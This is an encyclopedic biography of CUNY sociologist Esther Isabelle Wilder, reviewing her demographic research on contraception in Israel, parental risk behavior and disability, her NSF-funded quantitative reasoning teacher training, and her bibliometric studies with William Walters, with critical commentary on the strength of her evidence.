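# Esther Isabelle Wilder: Sociologist, Quantitative Reasoning Educator and Co-author of the 2023 Study of ChatGPT's Citations

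## Training in demography and career at Lehman College

Esther Isabelle Wilder is a professor of sociology at Lehman College in the Bronx and a member of the doctoral faculty at the Graduate Center in Manhattan, both part of the City University of New York (CUNY), the city's public university system. She trained as a demographer and has written on fertility, disability, college teaching and academic publishing. Outside sociology, she is known mostly for a 2023 article in *Scientific Reports*, in which she and the librarian William H. Walters measured how often ChatGPT invented references or made errors in them.

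Demography is the statistical study of populations through births, deaths, migration and related behavior, such as the use of contraception. Quantitative reasoning, which teachers also call numeracy or quantitative literacy, means using numbers and data critically in a real context. It differs from skill in formal mathematics, so a student who passes calculus may still misread a percentage in a news story. Bibliometrics is the measurement of scholarly publishing by counting publications, authors and citations.

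### Education and posts

Wilder started out in journalism, publishing some 100 news and feature stories in 1988 as a reporter at *The Recorder*, a daily paper in Greenfield, Massachusetts, according to her curriculum vitae from about 2014. She had begun college at Haverford in 1985, studied at Tel Aviv University in 1989, and received a bachelor's degree in journalism from the University of Massachusetts at Amherst in February 1991. She then went to Brown University, where she earned a master's degree in sociology in 1993 and a doctorate in May 1997. A fellowship from the National Institutes of Health supported her for the first four years there.

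She taught at the University of Rhode Island while finishing her doctorate, then was a visiting assistant professor at Wellesley College from 1997 to 1999. In early 1998 she also worked for three months as a consultant to the Nipmuc Tribal Office in Massachusetts, which wanted demographic analysis to support its recognition efforts. She started a tenure-track post at the University of Oklahoma in September 1999, left in May 2002, and joined Lehman as an assistant professor that September. Lehman promoted her to associate professor in January 2006 and to full professor in August 2012. She also lists herself as a member of the Graduate Center's doctoral faculty from August 2012.

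Wilder's profile on Lehman's website, *Esther Wilder*, describes interests ranging from the experience of disability to the economic effects of ethnicity and religion. A more recent biography from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Esther Wilder, Ph.D*, adds artificial intelligence. She was still at Lehman in January 2026, when she and CUNY colleagues co-edited an issue of *Numeracy*, the journal of the National Numeracy Network, according to Lehman College's *Democracy by the Numbers* (2026). By then she had spent two decades on the teaching of quantitative reasoning, much of it with federal grants. She first became known, though, for her research on families and fertility.

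### Contraception in Israel

In 1994, a small grant from Brown's population center funded Wilder's research on abortion and contraception among Jewish women in Israel. Large groups of Israeli Jews had immigrated from countries with quite different family planning habits, so a demographer could study whether those differences would persist as Israel grew richer.

In *The Contraceptive Revolution in Israel*, Wilder (2000) compared the Israel Fertility Survey of 1974–75 with the Study of Fertility and Family Formation of 1987–88. Between the surveys, the pill and the intrauterine device largely replaced both the use of no family planning and reliance on withdrawal or abortion, which Wilder classed together as less effective ways of controlling fertility. Differences between ethnic groups narrowed, but a woman's religiosity and household income still helped to predict her family planning in the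 later survey, much as they had in the earlier one.

Wilder published two further articles on the subject the same year. One showed that education, employment and ethnic origin had become weaker predictors of which women had abortions, while other factors had become stronger ones. The other examined contraception at first intercourse. Most Jewish women who first had sex between 1962 and 1988 used none, and the share who did hardly changed, but those who did increasingly chose effective methods. Women with more education and women who had done military service were more likely to have used contraception.

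Comparisons of this kind describe change in a population well but explain its causes much less well. Two surveys 13 years apart do not track individual women as they switch from withdrawal to the pill. Israel's economy grew between the surveys, but the available contraceptives and the country's abortion law also changed. In her abortion article, Wilder gave weight to all of these factors, along with social norms.

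### Parents' risks and teenagers' first sex

Cause is harder to establish in the study that brought Wilder her first wide press coverage. In *Risky Parental Behavior and Adolescent Sexual Activity at First Coitus* (2002), published in the health policy journal *The Milbank Quarterly*, Wilder and Toni Terling Watt asked whether parents who take risks with their own health have children who start having sex earlier.

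Their data came from the first wave (1994–95) of the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health (Add Health). According to Lisa Remez's 2003 summary of the article for the Guttmacher Institute, a reproductive health research organization, the sample included more than 9,000 adolescents of each sex in grades 7 to 12 and was weighted to be nationally representative. One parent of each adolescent, the mother in 95% of cases, also filled in a questionnaire. Three parental behaviors counted as risky: smoking, heavy drinking in the past month (five or more drinks at a time), and rarely or never wearing a seat belt.

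Wilder and Watt used binary logit models, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or do not. If p is the probability that a teenager has had sex, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the model treats the logarithm of the odds as a sum:

log[p/(1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a characteristic such as age, family income or having a parent who smokes. Raising e to the power of a characteristic's coefficient b gives its odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change when that characteristic increases by one unit and the others stay the same. An odds ratio of 1 means no association.

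The list of other characteristics was long. It covered family income, welfare receipt, parents' education, race, religion, living arrangements and area of residence. It also covered the teenagers' own smoking, binge drinking and delinquency, their friends' use of alcohol or drugs, and how often each parent was around when the child left for school, came home and went to bed. The odds ratios that remained, as the Guttmacher Institute reported them, were these:

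| Parent's behavior | Ever had sex, daughters | Ever had sex, sons | Sex before 15, daughters | Sex before 15, sons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Rarely or never using a seat belt | no significant link | 1.3 | no significant link | no significant link |
| Heavy drinking | no significant link | no significant link | no significant link | no significant link |

About 37% of the girls in the sample had had sex. For a girl whose probability would otherwise be 37%, an odds ratio of 1.5 means odds of 0.88 instead of 0.59, or a probability of about 47%. That difference is sizable, but smaller than a 50% increase in probability.

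The results in the table are also less consistent than the article's abstract suggests, since the abstract treats parents who "engage in risky behaviors" as a single group. Parental smoking accounts for nearly all of the result, while parental drinking had no independent association with any outcome. Wilder and Watt reported that parental behavior was a poor predictor of contraceptive use, except that sons of smokers were somewhat more likely to have used contraception the first time they had sex (an odds ratio of 1.3). That association was no longer statistically significant after they accounted for whether parents and children had talked about contraception.

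The data cannot establish whether a parent's smoking causes a child to have sex earlier. Statistical controls account only for what the questionnaires measured, and families differ in many ways that no questionnaire records. Wilder and Watt acknowledged that they did not know when the behaviors had started, so a parent's smoking in 1995 might have come after the child first had sex. Interviewing the same families repeatedly would help establish the order of events, but it would not remove the unmeasured differences between families. Wilder and Watt preferred the explanation that parents act as role models, and suggested that parents who feel little control over their lives are especially likely to have children at risk.

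They then went further than this evidence supports. Remez quotes their conclusion that campaigns urging parents to behave responsibly were "likely to help reduce precocious and unsafe sexual activity among teens," which follows only if the link is causal. Some of the press coverage that Wilder lists was even less careful, with the headlines "Parents' Risky Behavior Rubs off on Children" and "Kids Follow in Parents' Risky Footsteps." The claim in the headline of Remez's digest, that the parents' habits "may be linked" to the odds of sexual debut, was about as strong as the evidence allows.

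### The Oklahoma disability survey

While Wilder was at the University of Oklahoma, the state's Office of Handicapped Concerns gave her $24,000 to study what Oklahomans with disabilities needed and whether they were getting it. She finished the report in June 2002.

For *The Needs of Individuals With Disabilities in Oklahoma* (Wilder, 2002), Wilder's team collected its own data rather than using an existing national sample. The team sent out more than 9,000 questionnaires, mostly through the mailing lists of agencies and disability organizations, and offered versions in large print, Braille and audiotape. People returned 1,090 on paper and completed another 54 online. Of these 1,144 responses, 599 came from people with disabilities and 326 from parents of children with disabilities. Most of the rest came from relatives, caregivers and directors of organizations.

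Paper returns came to roughly 12% of the forms sent out, but Wilder declined to calculate a response rate because she did not know how many forms had reached an eligible person. Some went to old addresses, and some organizations may never have passed theirs on. Distributing forms through agencies also favored people already in touch with services. Wilder wrote that 76% of "Oklahoma residents with disabilities" received government support, but that figure describes only her respondents, and the true figure for the state may well have been lower.

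Within those limits, the survey found striking poverty. Families had a median income of $18,133 a year, compared with $33,235 for all Oklahoma households in 1999–2000. Respondents who lived alone had a median income of $8,760.

Respondents also rated 56 needs from 1 to 5, once for importance and once for satisfaction. Adequate public insurance for routine medical care ranked highest in importance, with an average of 4.78. The exact order is not very meaningful, since the top five needs were within 0.03 points of each other and all but one of the 56 averaged above 4.2. The satisfaction scores varied more and are probably more useful. Respondents were least satisfied with employers' attitudes toward hiring disabled people (2.09) and with discrimination by insurance companies (2.11), and most satisfied with the ability to vote by absentee ballot (3.39).

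Wilder concluded that people were generally least satisfied with how their most important needs were met. Insurance discrimination fits this conclusion well, ranking second in importance and second from last in satisfaction. Other items fit badly, such as routine medical coverage, which ranked first in importance and in the upper half for satisfaction, and sensitivity among police and other officials, which ranked sixth in importance and seventh in satisfaction.

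About 40% of the questionnaires included written comments. Health care came up most often, in 40% of the comments, followed by government benefits in 21%. Several people objected to Medicaid's limit of three prescriptions a month. Others described invisible illnesses. A 56-year-old woman with a chronic illness wrote of the public's attitude: "You're either supposed to get well or die." Wilder's recommendations to the state included closer supervision of residential facilities, clearer information about benefits, and a review of whether health agencies should buy equipment for home use instead of renting it.

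The comments became the central part of a book, *Voices from the Heartland* (Wilder and Walters, 2005). It opens with an account of the Oklahoma study, then covers economic assistance, health care, education, employment, transportation and advocacy. Wilder and Walters use residents' firsthand accounts to ask whether the billions of tax dollars spent each year on disability programs reach people in a form that helps them.

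### *Wheeling and Dealing*

Wilder's next book, *Wheeling and Dealing* (2006), draws on in-depth interviews with 32 men and women who had spinal cord injuries, rather than on a mass questionnaire. The interviews covered bodily health, sex, religion, politics, work, money and whether the person wanted to walk again, and Wilder discusses them alongside existing research on each subject.

*Wheeling and Dealing* takes up a debate within disability studies. Under the biomedical model, disability comes from the body, such as a damaged spinal cord that stops a person from walking, while under the social model it comes from the surroundings, such as stairs without ramps and employers who will not hire disabled people. Many activists favor the social model, partly because it makes disability something a society can fix. According to the publisher's synopsis, many of Wilder's interviewees thought their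 disabilities made sense "only as a combination of internal impairments and external circumstances."

Meghan, who is quadriplegic and needs daily care from an attendant, complained that people assume disabled women are asexual, a problem caused by other people's attitudes. She also said that her injury had affected her sexual performance, though not her pleasure, and a change in attitudes would not alter that. Travis, who had hoped to play professional football before a motorcycle accident, found that other men no longer saw him as a threat, and he rather liked that. But he minded that many people were too uncomfortable to deal with him at all.

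The 32 interviews are enough to support Wilder's claim that a strictly social account of disability leaves out things some disabled people consider central to their lives, but too few to establish how common any of these views is among people with spinal cord injuries.

Vanderbilt University Press, which published the book, had already given the project its 2004 Goldberg Prize for work in medicine. The press's faculty editorial committee chose the winner, so the award reflects the publisher's confidence more than outside opinion. Wilder lists three independent notices of the book: one in *Paraplegia News* (2008), one by Sally Rosenthal for an online guide to disability resources (2008), and an academic review by Nick Watson in *Disability & Society* (2009).

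## Training college instructors to teach quantitative reasoning

By the time *Wheeling and Dealing* came out in 2006, Wilder was also working to address the weak number skills and fear of mathematics that many Lehman students brought to her classrooms. She wrote in a 2012 conference paper, *Teaching Quantitative Literacy/Quantitative Reasoning (QL/QR) Skills*, that the college's entering students had a median SAT mathematics score of about 450 out of 800 in 2008, and that more than three quarters of students scored below the national median. Many also had little time to catch up, since 63% of full-time students were caring for another person and 35% worked for pay at least 21 hours a week.

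### Data analysis in sociology courses

In 2003, Lehman began building data analysis into its ordinary sociology courses so that students would practice working with numbers while learning sociology. This approach, called Integrating Data Analysis, had been developed by the American Sociological Association and the Social Science Data Analysis Network. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US federal agency that funds research and science education, supported the work at Lehman with $175,000 from 2004 to 2007, according to Wilder's curriculum vitae.

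In *Responding to the Quantitative Literacy Gap Among Students in Sociology Courses*, Wilder (2009) evaluated the effort using assessment data from students and faculty in fall 2004 and spring 2006. Students in courses with a data analysis component significantly improved their scores on quantitative skills tests. Students whose instructors had them work actively with data on computers were more comfortable with data and more interested in it. The students who felt most comfortable also had especially strong skills.

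She also found that students who learned a wide variety of data skills became more interested in working with data, but those who learned a narrower range scored higher. However, students whose assignments and exams covered many skills were less interested in data, but their test scores improved more.

Most of these results are associations, and for some the cause could run in either direction. Comfort with data may help students learn, but students who are already good with numbers are also likely to feel comfortable with data. Higher scores also need a comparison group, since some students would improve on a second test through practice or other courses.

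Wilder's second article on the project, published in *Teaching Sociology* in 2010, used feedback from students, faculty and alumni. According to Wilder's later summary, all three groups recognized the importance of quantitative skills. That can help persuade a department to change its courses, but it doesn't show that students learned more.

### Why one mathematics course is not enough

Wilder thinks colleges cannot solve this problem with a single mathematics course. In her view, reading a graph, criticizing a research design and deciding whether a figure supports a claim depend on knowing something about the subject, so students need to practice these skills within that subject. She also thinks they need to practice repeatedly, as they do with writing. She often quotes Derek Bok, a former president of Harvard, who wrote that numeracy "is not something mastered in a single course."

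She also argues, on a teaching website hosted by the Science Education Resource Center at Carleton College (SERC, 2012), that research has not shown that traditional remedial mathematics courses improve students' performance. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because even if remedial courses do little, teaching quantitative reasoning across the curriculum might not do any better. Her position also does not rule out a dedicated course. Most participants in her early workshops rated a foundational course in quantitative reasoning as very important for Lehman students.

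If every department is to teach with numbers, many instructors will have to do so for the first time. In 2010, Wilder and the economist Dene Hurley started a workshop for them at Lehman. Each year for five years, about a dozen faculty and doctoral students enrolled and met for ten monthly sessions of three hours or a little more.

Some of the instructors needed help with the material themselves. In 2011–12, Wilder gave ten of them, seven from the sciences and three from the humanities, a question from her course on death and dying. The question was about a pie chart that divided cremations in the United States by racial and ethnic group. Five chose the correct answer, that about 3 in every 100 cremations were among Hispanics. The other five chose "all of the above," which included the claim that African Americans were twice as likely as Asians to be cremated.

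The chart cannot support that claim, because it shows only each group's share of cremations. The probability that a member of a group is cremated also depends on how many people in the group die:

P(cremated | group) = P(group | cremated) × P(cremated) / P(group)

Here P(group) is the group's share of all deaths. A large group can have a large slice of the pie even if its members rarely choose cremation. The question illustrates the difference between quantitative reasoning and formal mathematics because it requires almost no calculation.

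After a discussion, seven of the ten correctly answered a similar question about religion. A gain of two people on a different question is weak evidence of learning. The first result led Wilder to decide that her next course would also have to strengthen instructors' own skills.

### How NICHE worked

The Numeracy Infusion Course for Higher Education (NICHE) extended the training to instructors from nearly all of CUNY's colleges. The NSF provided $600,000 for 2011 to 2015, and Wilder directed the project with Hurley and Frank Wang, a mathematician at LaGuardia Community College. William Walters coordinated the recorded presentations and supplied the voice-over, according to NICHE (2012).

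After the first summer, in 2013, applicants competed for places by explaining what quantitative reasoning meant to them and what they hoped to gain. *The Key Components of a Numeracy Infusion Course for Higher Education (NICHE)* (Wilder, Waring and colleagues, 2013) describes a first group of 20 that included the course's developers, campus representatives Wilder had already selected, and colleagues those representatives recruited.

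Each course began with a two-day in-person meeting. The 2013 participants had given their own students a critical thinking test the previous semester, and at the meeting they scored the answers together. They saw firsthand what CUNY students could and could not do. They also discussed *Innumeracy*, John Allen Paulos's popular book about the consequences of being bad with numbers.

Eight online units followed, each lasting a week and taking six to eight hours. Their topics were:

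1. Making numbers meaningful
2. Setting learning outcomes
3. How the brain handles quantitative problems
4. Combining numbers with writing
5. Discovery methods, in which students test ideas for themselves
6. Graphs and other ways of representing data
7. Assessing what students have learned
8. Stereotypes and culture

Participants worked through readings, videos, discussions and about three hands-on activities per unit, on their own schedule but with weekly deadlines. They also prepared materials for a course of their own. They first wrote three learning goals, one each for knowledge, skills and attitudes, and revised them after other participants commented. They then drafted and revised a lesson plan in the same way, followed by a method for assessing whether students had learned from it. Those who finished received $1,500, plus $300 if they later submitted assessment data and a report on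 a course they had taught with the new material.

One exercise used the Monty Hall problem. In the version published by NICHE (2014), a contestant picks one of three doors, only one of which hides a prize. The host always opens a different door with no prize behind it, then lets the contestant switch to the last door. Participants wrote down whether they would switch. Then they played with a partner, switching in at least ten games and staying in at least ten, and entered their wins in a shared spreadsheet.

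Switching doubles the chance of winning, though many people expect it to make no difference. The first pick is right one time in three, so staying wins that often. When the first pick is wrong, the host has to open the only other losing door, so switching wins two times in three. A pair that plays ten games each way should expect about 6.7 wins from switching and 3.3 from staying.

Ten games is a small sample, however. Any one pair has about a 9% chance of finding that switching does no better than staying. With ten pairs, at least one will probably get a misleading result, but their combined 200 games will almost certainly favor switching. Participants therefore learn about sample size as well as probability from the spreadsheet.

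Not every exercise suited every field. Participants had to graph "The Three Little Pigs," which a psychologist called clever, but a biologist said biology students would be better off graphing actual data. Some participants also struggled with the software or with fitting the work into their summer.

In a 2014 conference paper, *A Numeracy Infusion Course for Higher Education (NICHE)*, Wilder, Waring and colleagues compared the first group's skills before and after the course. The average score on a 20-question test rose from 16.45 to 17.72, a statistically significant gain for about a dozen people. There was little room for improvement because everyone had already answered eight of the questions correctly. The largest gain was on interpreting medical test results, where the share of correct answers rose from 18% to 73%. Questions of this kind often involve the same kind of confusion as the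 cremation chart, in this case between the chance that a sick person tests positive and the chance that a person who tests positive is sick. No other individual question showed a significant change, and scores on some fell, including one on very large numbers, where the share of correct answers dropped from 91% to 64%.

### What the instructors reported

A successor, Numeracy Infusion for College Educators (NICE), began in 2017 with further NSF support. It used the same eight units but focused on three Bronx colleges that are federally designated Hispanic-Serving Institutions, meaning that at least a quarter of their full-time-equivalent undergraduates are Hispanic.

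In *Mentoring Faculty Through a Quantitative Reasoning Professional Development Program*, Wilder (2020) evaluated the 2010 to 2019 groups from the Lehman workshop, NICHE and NICE together. Of the 123 people admitted, 102 finished. They taught subjects ranging from mathematics to music. Most of those who left cited a lack of time, other commitments or personal reasons.

Among the faculty surveyed about why they had joined, 81% rated concern for students as very important and 78% said the same of interest in the topic. Only 14% called the money very important, although another 34% called it somewhat important. At the end, 53 people who had completed NICHE or NICE answered questions about its effects:

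| As a result of the program, I... | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree |
|---|---|---|
| plan to place a heavier emphasis on quantitative reasoning in my courses | 60.4% | 30.2% |
| have become familiar with new strategies and tools for teaching it | 67.9% | 22.6% |
| have become engaged in a network of CUNY faculty committed to teaching it | 52.8% | 32.1% |

The first row represents 48 of the 70 people admitted to NICHE and NICE. Dropouts and missing answers cannot explain the result, because even if nobody else planned any change, 69% of those admitted did.

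A bigger problem is that the questions concern plans and impressions. Wilder acknowledges that social desirability bias may have led respondents to give the answers they thought the organizers wanted, especially since department chairs or program leaders had recruited some of them. The programs also paid people to finish, and their director wrote the evaluation. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much the course changed people who already cared enough about the subject to apply.

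The comments give some reason to think the change was real. A sociologist wrote that before the program they had never thought about adding quantitative reasoning to a course. An English instructor planned to stop presenting statistics in lectures and start asking students to draw their own conclusions from data. People are less likely to invent such specific changes out of politeness, but the comments describe teaching that had mostly not happened yet.

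The training was meant to help students, but little published evidence shows whether it did. Wilder writes that the CUNY programs "have been shown to improve students' QR performance and attitudes," and cites three works. Two are her 2009 and 2010 articles on the earlier project in sociology courses. Her references list the third, *A Quantitative Reasoning Faculty Development Program and Its Impact on Teaching and Student Learning* (Wilder et al., 2021), as a manuscript in preparation. It is not among the publications in SERC's *Quantitative Reasoning Publications and Presentations* (2014), a list that the project kept up to 2021. The list does include a 2015 case study by Wang of students' skill at reasoning about probabilities, but one case study could not establish what happened in the courses of a hundred instructors.

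### Mathematical autobiographies

In the last unit of NICHE and NICE, instructors were asked to describe their history with mathematics, including their best and worst memories. Wilder and her Lehman colleague Rebecca West analyzed the accounts of 61 participants, 42 of them women, in *The Mathematical Autobiographies of College Faculty* (2023). They sorted the comments into positive, negative and other, then compared groups by gender, ethnicity and discipline.

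Half of the women (21 of 42) reported clearly negative experiences, compared with 4 of the 19 men. Twelve participants, all women, described obvious gender inequality or discrimination. One recalled a teacher telling the class that she was bad at mathematics, although she was the only girl who scored above 90 on the exam. Another had a ninth-grade algebra teacher who routinely said that girls could not do math.

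Women were also more likely than men to give wholly or mainly positive accounts (45% against 32%). Nearly half of the men fit neither category, but only two of the women did. Part of the gender difference may therefore reflect how strongly or fully men and women wrote about their experiences.

The setting may also have influenced the answers. Participants wrote on a discussion board where colleagues could read and reply, in a unit whose readings covered gender gaps in mathematics and stereotype threat, the idea that fear of confirming a stereotype can harm a person's performance. The discussion and readings may have reminded participants of forgotten incidents, or encouraged them to interpret a bad teacher as a sexist one. Wilder and West note that people who choose to teach quantitative reasoning may differ from the general population, and that some participants may have avoided certain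 topics in an open forum.

The accounts are still useful for understanding how people come to avoid mathematics. Several instructors traced their avoidance to one teacher or one course, often calculus. Some came back to numbers years later when they needed statistics for a subject they cared about, which fits Wilder's case for teaching numbers in context. Wilder and West also recommend the exercise for students, but say researchers still need to test whether it improves attitudes or skills.

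### From DARE to SHINE

*Lehman Sociology Professor Awarded $1.5 Million National Science Foundation Grant* (Lehman College, 2018) announced Wilder's fourth NSF project, a five-year program to train more than 100 instructors from CUNY and from Hispanic-Serving Institutions elsewhere. Under the Data Analysis Research Experience (DARE), the instructors' students would help compile a dataset and then analyze it, working with spreadsheets, rates, percentages, tables and graphs.

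The plan included a "rigorous evaluation component," with instructors testing students' skills and interest in data at the beginning and end of every semester. These tests would be clearly better evidence than instructors' reports of their plans, although separating the program's effect from ordinary progress would still require a comparison with similar students outside it. The evaluation could have filled the largest gap in Wilder's evidence, but the project's publication list, which stops in 2021, includes no student results from it. DARE ran from 2018 to 2023, and Wilder and West mention it only as a program in which they use the autobiography exercise informally.

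The fifth and largest project is the STEM Hub for Innovation in Numeracy Education (SHINE). According to Lehman College's *$3 Million NSF Grant Will Build Numeracy Education Infrastructure* (2025), SHINE will use $3 million over five years to build an online center for students and teachers, and will support colleges in New York, Texas and Arizona. The plan is to train about 50 instructors, roughly half as many as DARE, and to give 100 students intensive research training. Thousands more students would take courses from participating instructors. The website will also direct students to internships and jobs.

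Lehman announced the award in July 2025, so if SHINE has kept to its schedule, it is now in its second year and will continue until about 2030. It is too early to expect results for students. Wilder has said she hopes to learn which teaching practices, kinds of mentoring and learning environments meaningfully improve students' skills, a question her earlier evaluations left mostly unanswered.

### Numeracy and social justice

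Wilder has long presented this work as a way of reducing inequality. She argues that quantitative skills are unequally distributed, citing national data from 2009 in which 44% of white eighth graders were proficient in mathematics, compared with 17% of Hispanic and 12% of Black students. She points to research linking these skills to employment and wages, and argues that people who cannot handle numbers are also at a disadvantage in politics, retirement planning and other everyday decisions. By this reasoning, teaching quantitative reasoning well at a university like CUNY gives disadvantaged students skills that more privileged students are more likely to have already.

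The first step is well supported. The links with jobs and wages are harder to interpret, because people with strong quantitative skills often also went to better schools and had richer parents. The last step depends on whether training instructors improves students' skills, and the student data needed to show this are missing. A program could also help everyone equally and leave the gap as wide as before, unless it especially reached disadvantaged students. Wilder's focus on CUNY and Hispanic-Serving Institutions is a reasonable response to that concern.

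One of Wilder's own participants, a sociologist at a community college, raised a different objection. In an autobiography quoted by Wilder and West, she wrote that people often use statistics to maintain inequality and oppression, and she was uneasy with the idea that better data or wider numeracy would be "The Answer." Her objection is a fair warning against expecting too much from numeracy alone, but it does not refute Wilder, since people who understand statistics are better placed to challenge their misuse.

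Campus Reform, a conservative news site that covers American colleges, criticized Wilder in *Math skills are 'essential for social justice,' CUNY prof claims*. The article offers little direct argument against her, but its headline and its links to stories about teachers using mathematics as a "Trojan horse" for social justice imply that she was bringing politics into a skills course. It notes that participants had to read an academic paper titled "Quantitative Literacy for Social Justice," but also says that the program was almost entirely about promoting math skills.

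Wilder told Campus Reform that people with strong quantitative skills are more likely to succeed economically and "less vulnerable to being taken advantage of." She added that weak skills affect everyone. Many conservatives could accept much of this argument about opportunity if it were labeled differently. The disagreement is more about whether a course for instructors should describe its purpose in political terms, and the assigned reading gives critics some basis for their complaint.

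Wilder still uses the term. The issue of *Numeracy* she co-edited in January 2026, titled "Teaching Numeracy for Social Justice: Educational Equity," collects essays from several disciplines. Lehman College quotes her hope that it will advance teaching "in ways that promote equity, inclusion, and social justice." That goes somewhat further than her answers to Campus Reform, since it concerns how instructors teach numeracy as well as who gets to learn it.

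## Measuring scholarly publishing with William Walters

William H. Walters is a librarian who, like Wilder, has a doctorate in sociology. He has helped her win grants for her teaching projects since 2003 and co-wrote the ChatGPT study with her. He earned degrees in geography and library science, then specialized in demography at Brown, where he received his PhD in 2002. When the ChatGPT study came out in 2023, he was executive director of the library at Manhattan College (now Manhattan University). Southern Illinois University Carbondale later named him professor and dean of library affairs, in charge of its main library, special collections, museum and press, according to C&RL News' *People in the News*.

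Most of Walters's research concerns scholarly publishing and the choices libraries face when they pay for it. In his curriculum vitae, he lists 72 peer-reviewed articles, on subjects such as journal prices, e-books, Google Scholar and journal rankings. He wrote 12 of them with Wilder.

### A partnership since the 1990s

Walters held a predoctoral post at Brown's Population Studies and Training Center from September 1991 to August 1995, the same years Wilder had her fellowship there. The first joint work Wilder lists is a 1995 paper on the household income of American Jews in 1969 and 1989, which they presented at the annual meeting of the Population Association of America in New Orleans. They published two articles on the subject, in 1997 and 1998.

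Walters lists the Oklahoma disability study among his consulting clients, and he and Wilder co-wrote *Voices from the Heartland*, the 2005 book that resulted from it. By then he was also working on her teaching projects. Since December 2003 he has consulted for CUNY's research foundation, where he has written nine grant proposals with Wilder as principal investigator. Four of them brought in more than $2.8 million from the National Science Foundation, a total that cannot include the $3 million award for SHINE. His role grew to include statistics, assessment, mentoring instructors and making videos. He also composed "Prelude in C," the theme music for ten of NICHE's instructional videos.

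Walters, who helped design these projects, writes that they have led to "demonstrated improvements" in the quantitative reasoning of faculty and students at minority-serving institutions nationwide. For students, the claim is stronger than the published evaluations support.

Their joint articles moved from demography to publishing in 2003 and have stayed there:

| Years | Subject | Articles | First author |
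|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–1998 | Household income of American Jews | 2 | Walters, then Wilder |
| 2003 | The literature on later-life migration | 2 | Walters |
| 2007 | The cost of open-access publishing in the life sciences | 1 | Walters |
| 2015–2016 | Who writes the literature of library and information science | 2 | Walters |
| 2019–2021 | What sociologists publish, and how to measure it | 4 | Wilder |
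| 2023 | Errors in ChatGPT's citations | 1 | Walters |

### What a database covers

In these publishing studies, Wilder and Walters usually define a set of works or authors and look each one up in one or more databases. They record details such as the journal, the date and the number of authors, then count the results. The work is slow, but most of the difficulty is in deciding what belongs in the set, where to look and how much each item should count.

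In *Bibliographic index coverage of a multidisciplinary field*, Walters and Wilder (2003) applied this routine to research on later-life migration, the moves people make in older age. Walters had just finished his doctoral thesis on the subject. The topic is a good test for databases because gerontologists, geographers, economists and sociologists all write about it, so researchers cannot assume that one discipline's index covers everything.

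They evaluated how well 12 databases indexed this literature. The usual measure is coverage:

coverage = papers in the set that the database lists / all papers in the set

Five journals published 40% of the papers. Three were in social gerontology, one was in rural sociology and one was in regional science. Walters and Wilder found that the disciplines that publish the most on a subject don't necessarily have the indexes that cover it best. Four multidisciplinary databases each covered the field better than any single-subject index.

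They also found fairly little overlap among the 12 databases, which matters a great deal to anyone deciding how many to search. The number of papers that two databases list between them is:

A or B = A + B − both

Suppose a field has 100 papers, of which one database lists 60 and another lists 50. Searching both finds 90 papers if they have 20 in common, but only 60 if the first contains everything in the second. Walters and Wilder concluded that people working on topics like this one had to keep using a wide range of databases, both disciplinary and general.

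The rankings are more than twenty years old and come from one small field, so they are a poor guide to choosing a database today. The results of such studies also depend on how researchers assemble the set of papers. If they build it only from the databases they are testing, they leave out every paper that none of those databases lists, and all the coverage figures come out too high.

A search can also miss papers that the database contains. Walters studied this problem alone in *Comparative Recall and Precision of Simple and Expert Searches in Google Scholar* (2011), again using later-life migration as the test subject. Recall is the share of all relevant works that a search finds, and precision is the share of its results that are relevant. A search that returns everything in the database has perfect recall but very low precision.

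Walters ran 32 searches in Google Scholar and eight other databases. Nine were simple keyword searches, and demography librarians at three top universities wrote the other 23. On the simple searches, Google Scholar was well above average for both recall and precision. On the librarians' expert searches, it was only average within the first 50 results but was one of the few databases that kept returning relevant works at a reasonable rate after that.

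### Counting what sociologists publish

In their 2015 and 2016 articles on library science, Wilder and Walters started with a body of literature and examined who had contributed to it. That approach leaves out anyone who published nothing. For their research on American sociologists, they started with the sociologists themselves.

Wilder and Walters released the data as *New data on the publishing productivity of American sociologists* (2020). It covers 2,132 professors and associate professors in 426 departments, and lists each person's gender, rank, year and place of PhD, and publication counts from 2013 to 2017. They took articles from SocINDEX, a database of sociology research, and books mainly from Amazon. Faculty with no listings are included with a count of zero.

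Each person has four scores: articles, articles in high-impact journals, books, and books from high-impact publishers. Wilder and Walters scored books and articles separately because they consider the two different in character as well as in value. A combined score would also hide the difference between departments whose members mostly write books and those whose members mostly write articles.

Counting articles with several authors requires a rule for dividing the credit. Suppose one sociologist writes three articles alone and another writes six, each with two co-authors. If every article counts as one for each author, the second sociologist leads by six to three. If co-authors split one credit equally, the second gets a third of a credit for each article, and the first leads by three to two. Neither rule is obviously correct, since co-authors rarely do equal amounts of work. Wilder and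 Walters adjusted their counts for co-authorship, but they also published the number of authors on each article and the person's place in the byline, so readers can recalculate the scores using a different rule.

Wilder and Walters made other debatable choices. They gave no credit for editorials and letters, although the file includes them. They identified high-impact journals using CiteScore, which measures how often other works cite a journal's articles. They acknowledge that this may favor demographers and medical sociologists over historical sociologists and theorists, because journals in the first two fields generally attract more citations.

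Using these data, Wilder and Walters identified the highest-ranking faculty on each measure. They aimed for about 20 people per measure, but 26 tied for 15th place on books, so that list grew to 40. Five years is a short time to write books, so the counts do not separate people very finely.

The most productive men tended to work at the top research universities. Women with comparable records were especially likely to be among the most productive faculty at other kinds of institutions. Prolific sociologists published in much the same journals as everyone else, but they tended to return to journals that had published them.

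Wilder and Walters suggest that ambitious institutions below the top have benefited by hiring and keeping productive people without regard to gender. The data fit this explanation, but they also fit others. Wilder and Walters note, for example, that women may stand out at these institutions because the men who would have competed with them work at the top universities. The counts show where productive people work, but not who applied for the jobs or turned them down. They also exclude assistant professors, the rank at which many academics are first hired, so they are more useful for describing established faculty than for judging recent hiring.

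Sampling also affects the results. Wilder and Walters included everyone eligible at four of their six types of institution, but randomly sampled faculty at the other two. The data cover 47% of sociology faculty at major research universities outside the top 26, and 27% of those at master's-level institutions. The list of the most productive faculty includes 22 people from the first group, who represent about 47 people nationwide (22/0.47), and five from the second, who represent about 19. As a national ranking, the list would therefore omit around 39 people with similar records.

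### Choosing where to look

Many studies of this kind use Web of Science or Scopus, two large subscription databases that track citations between works. Wilder and Walters argued in a 2021 article that these databases "are not the only options" for research on the social sciences. The article also documents how they compiled the sociology data.

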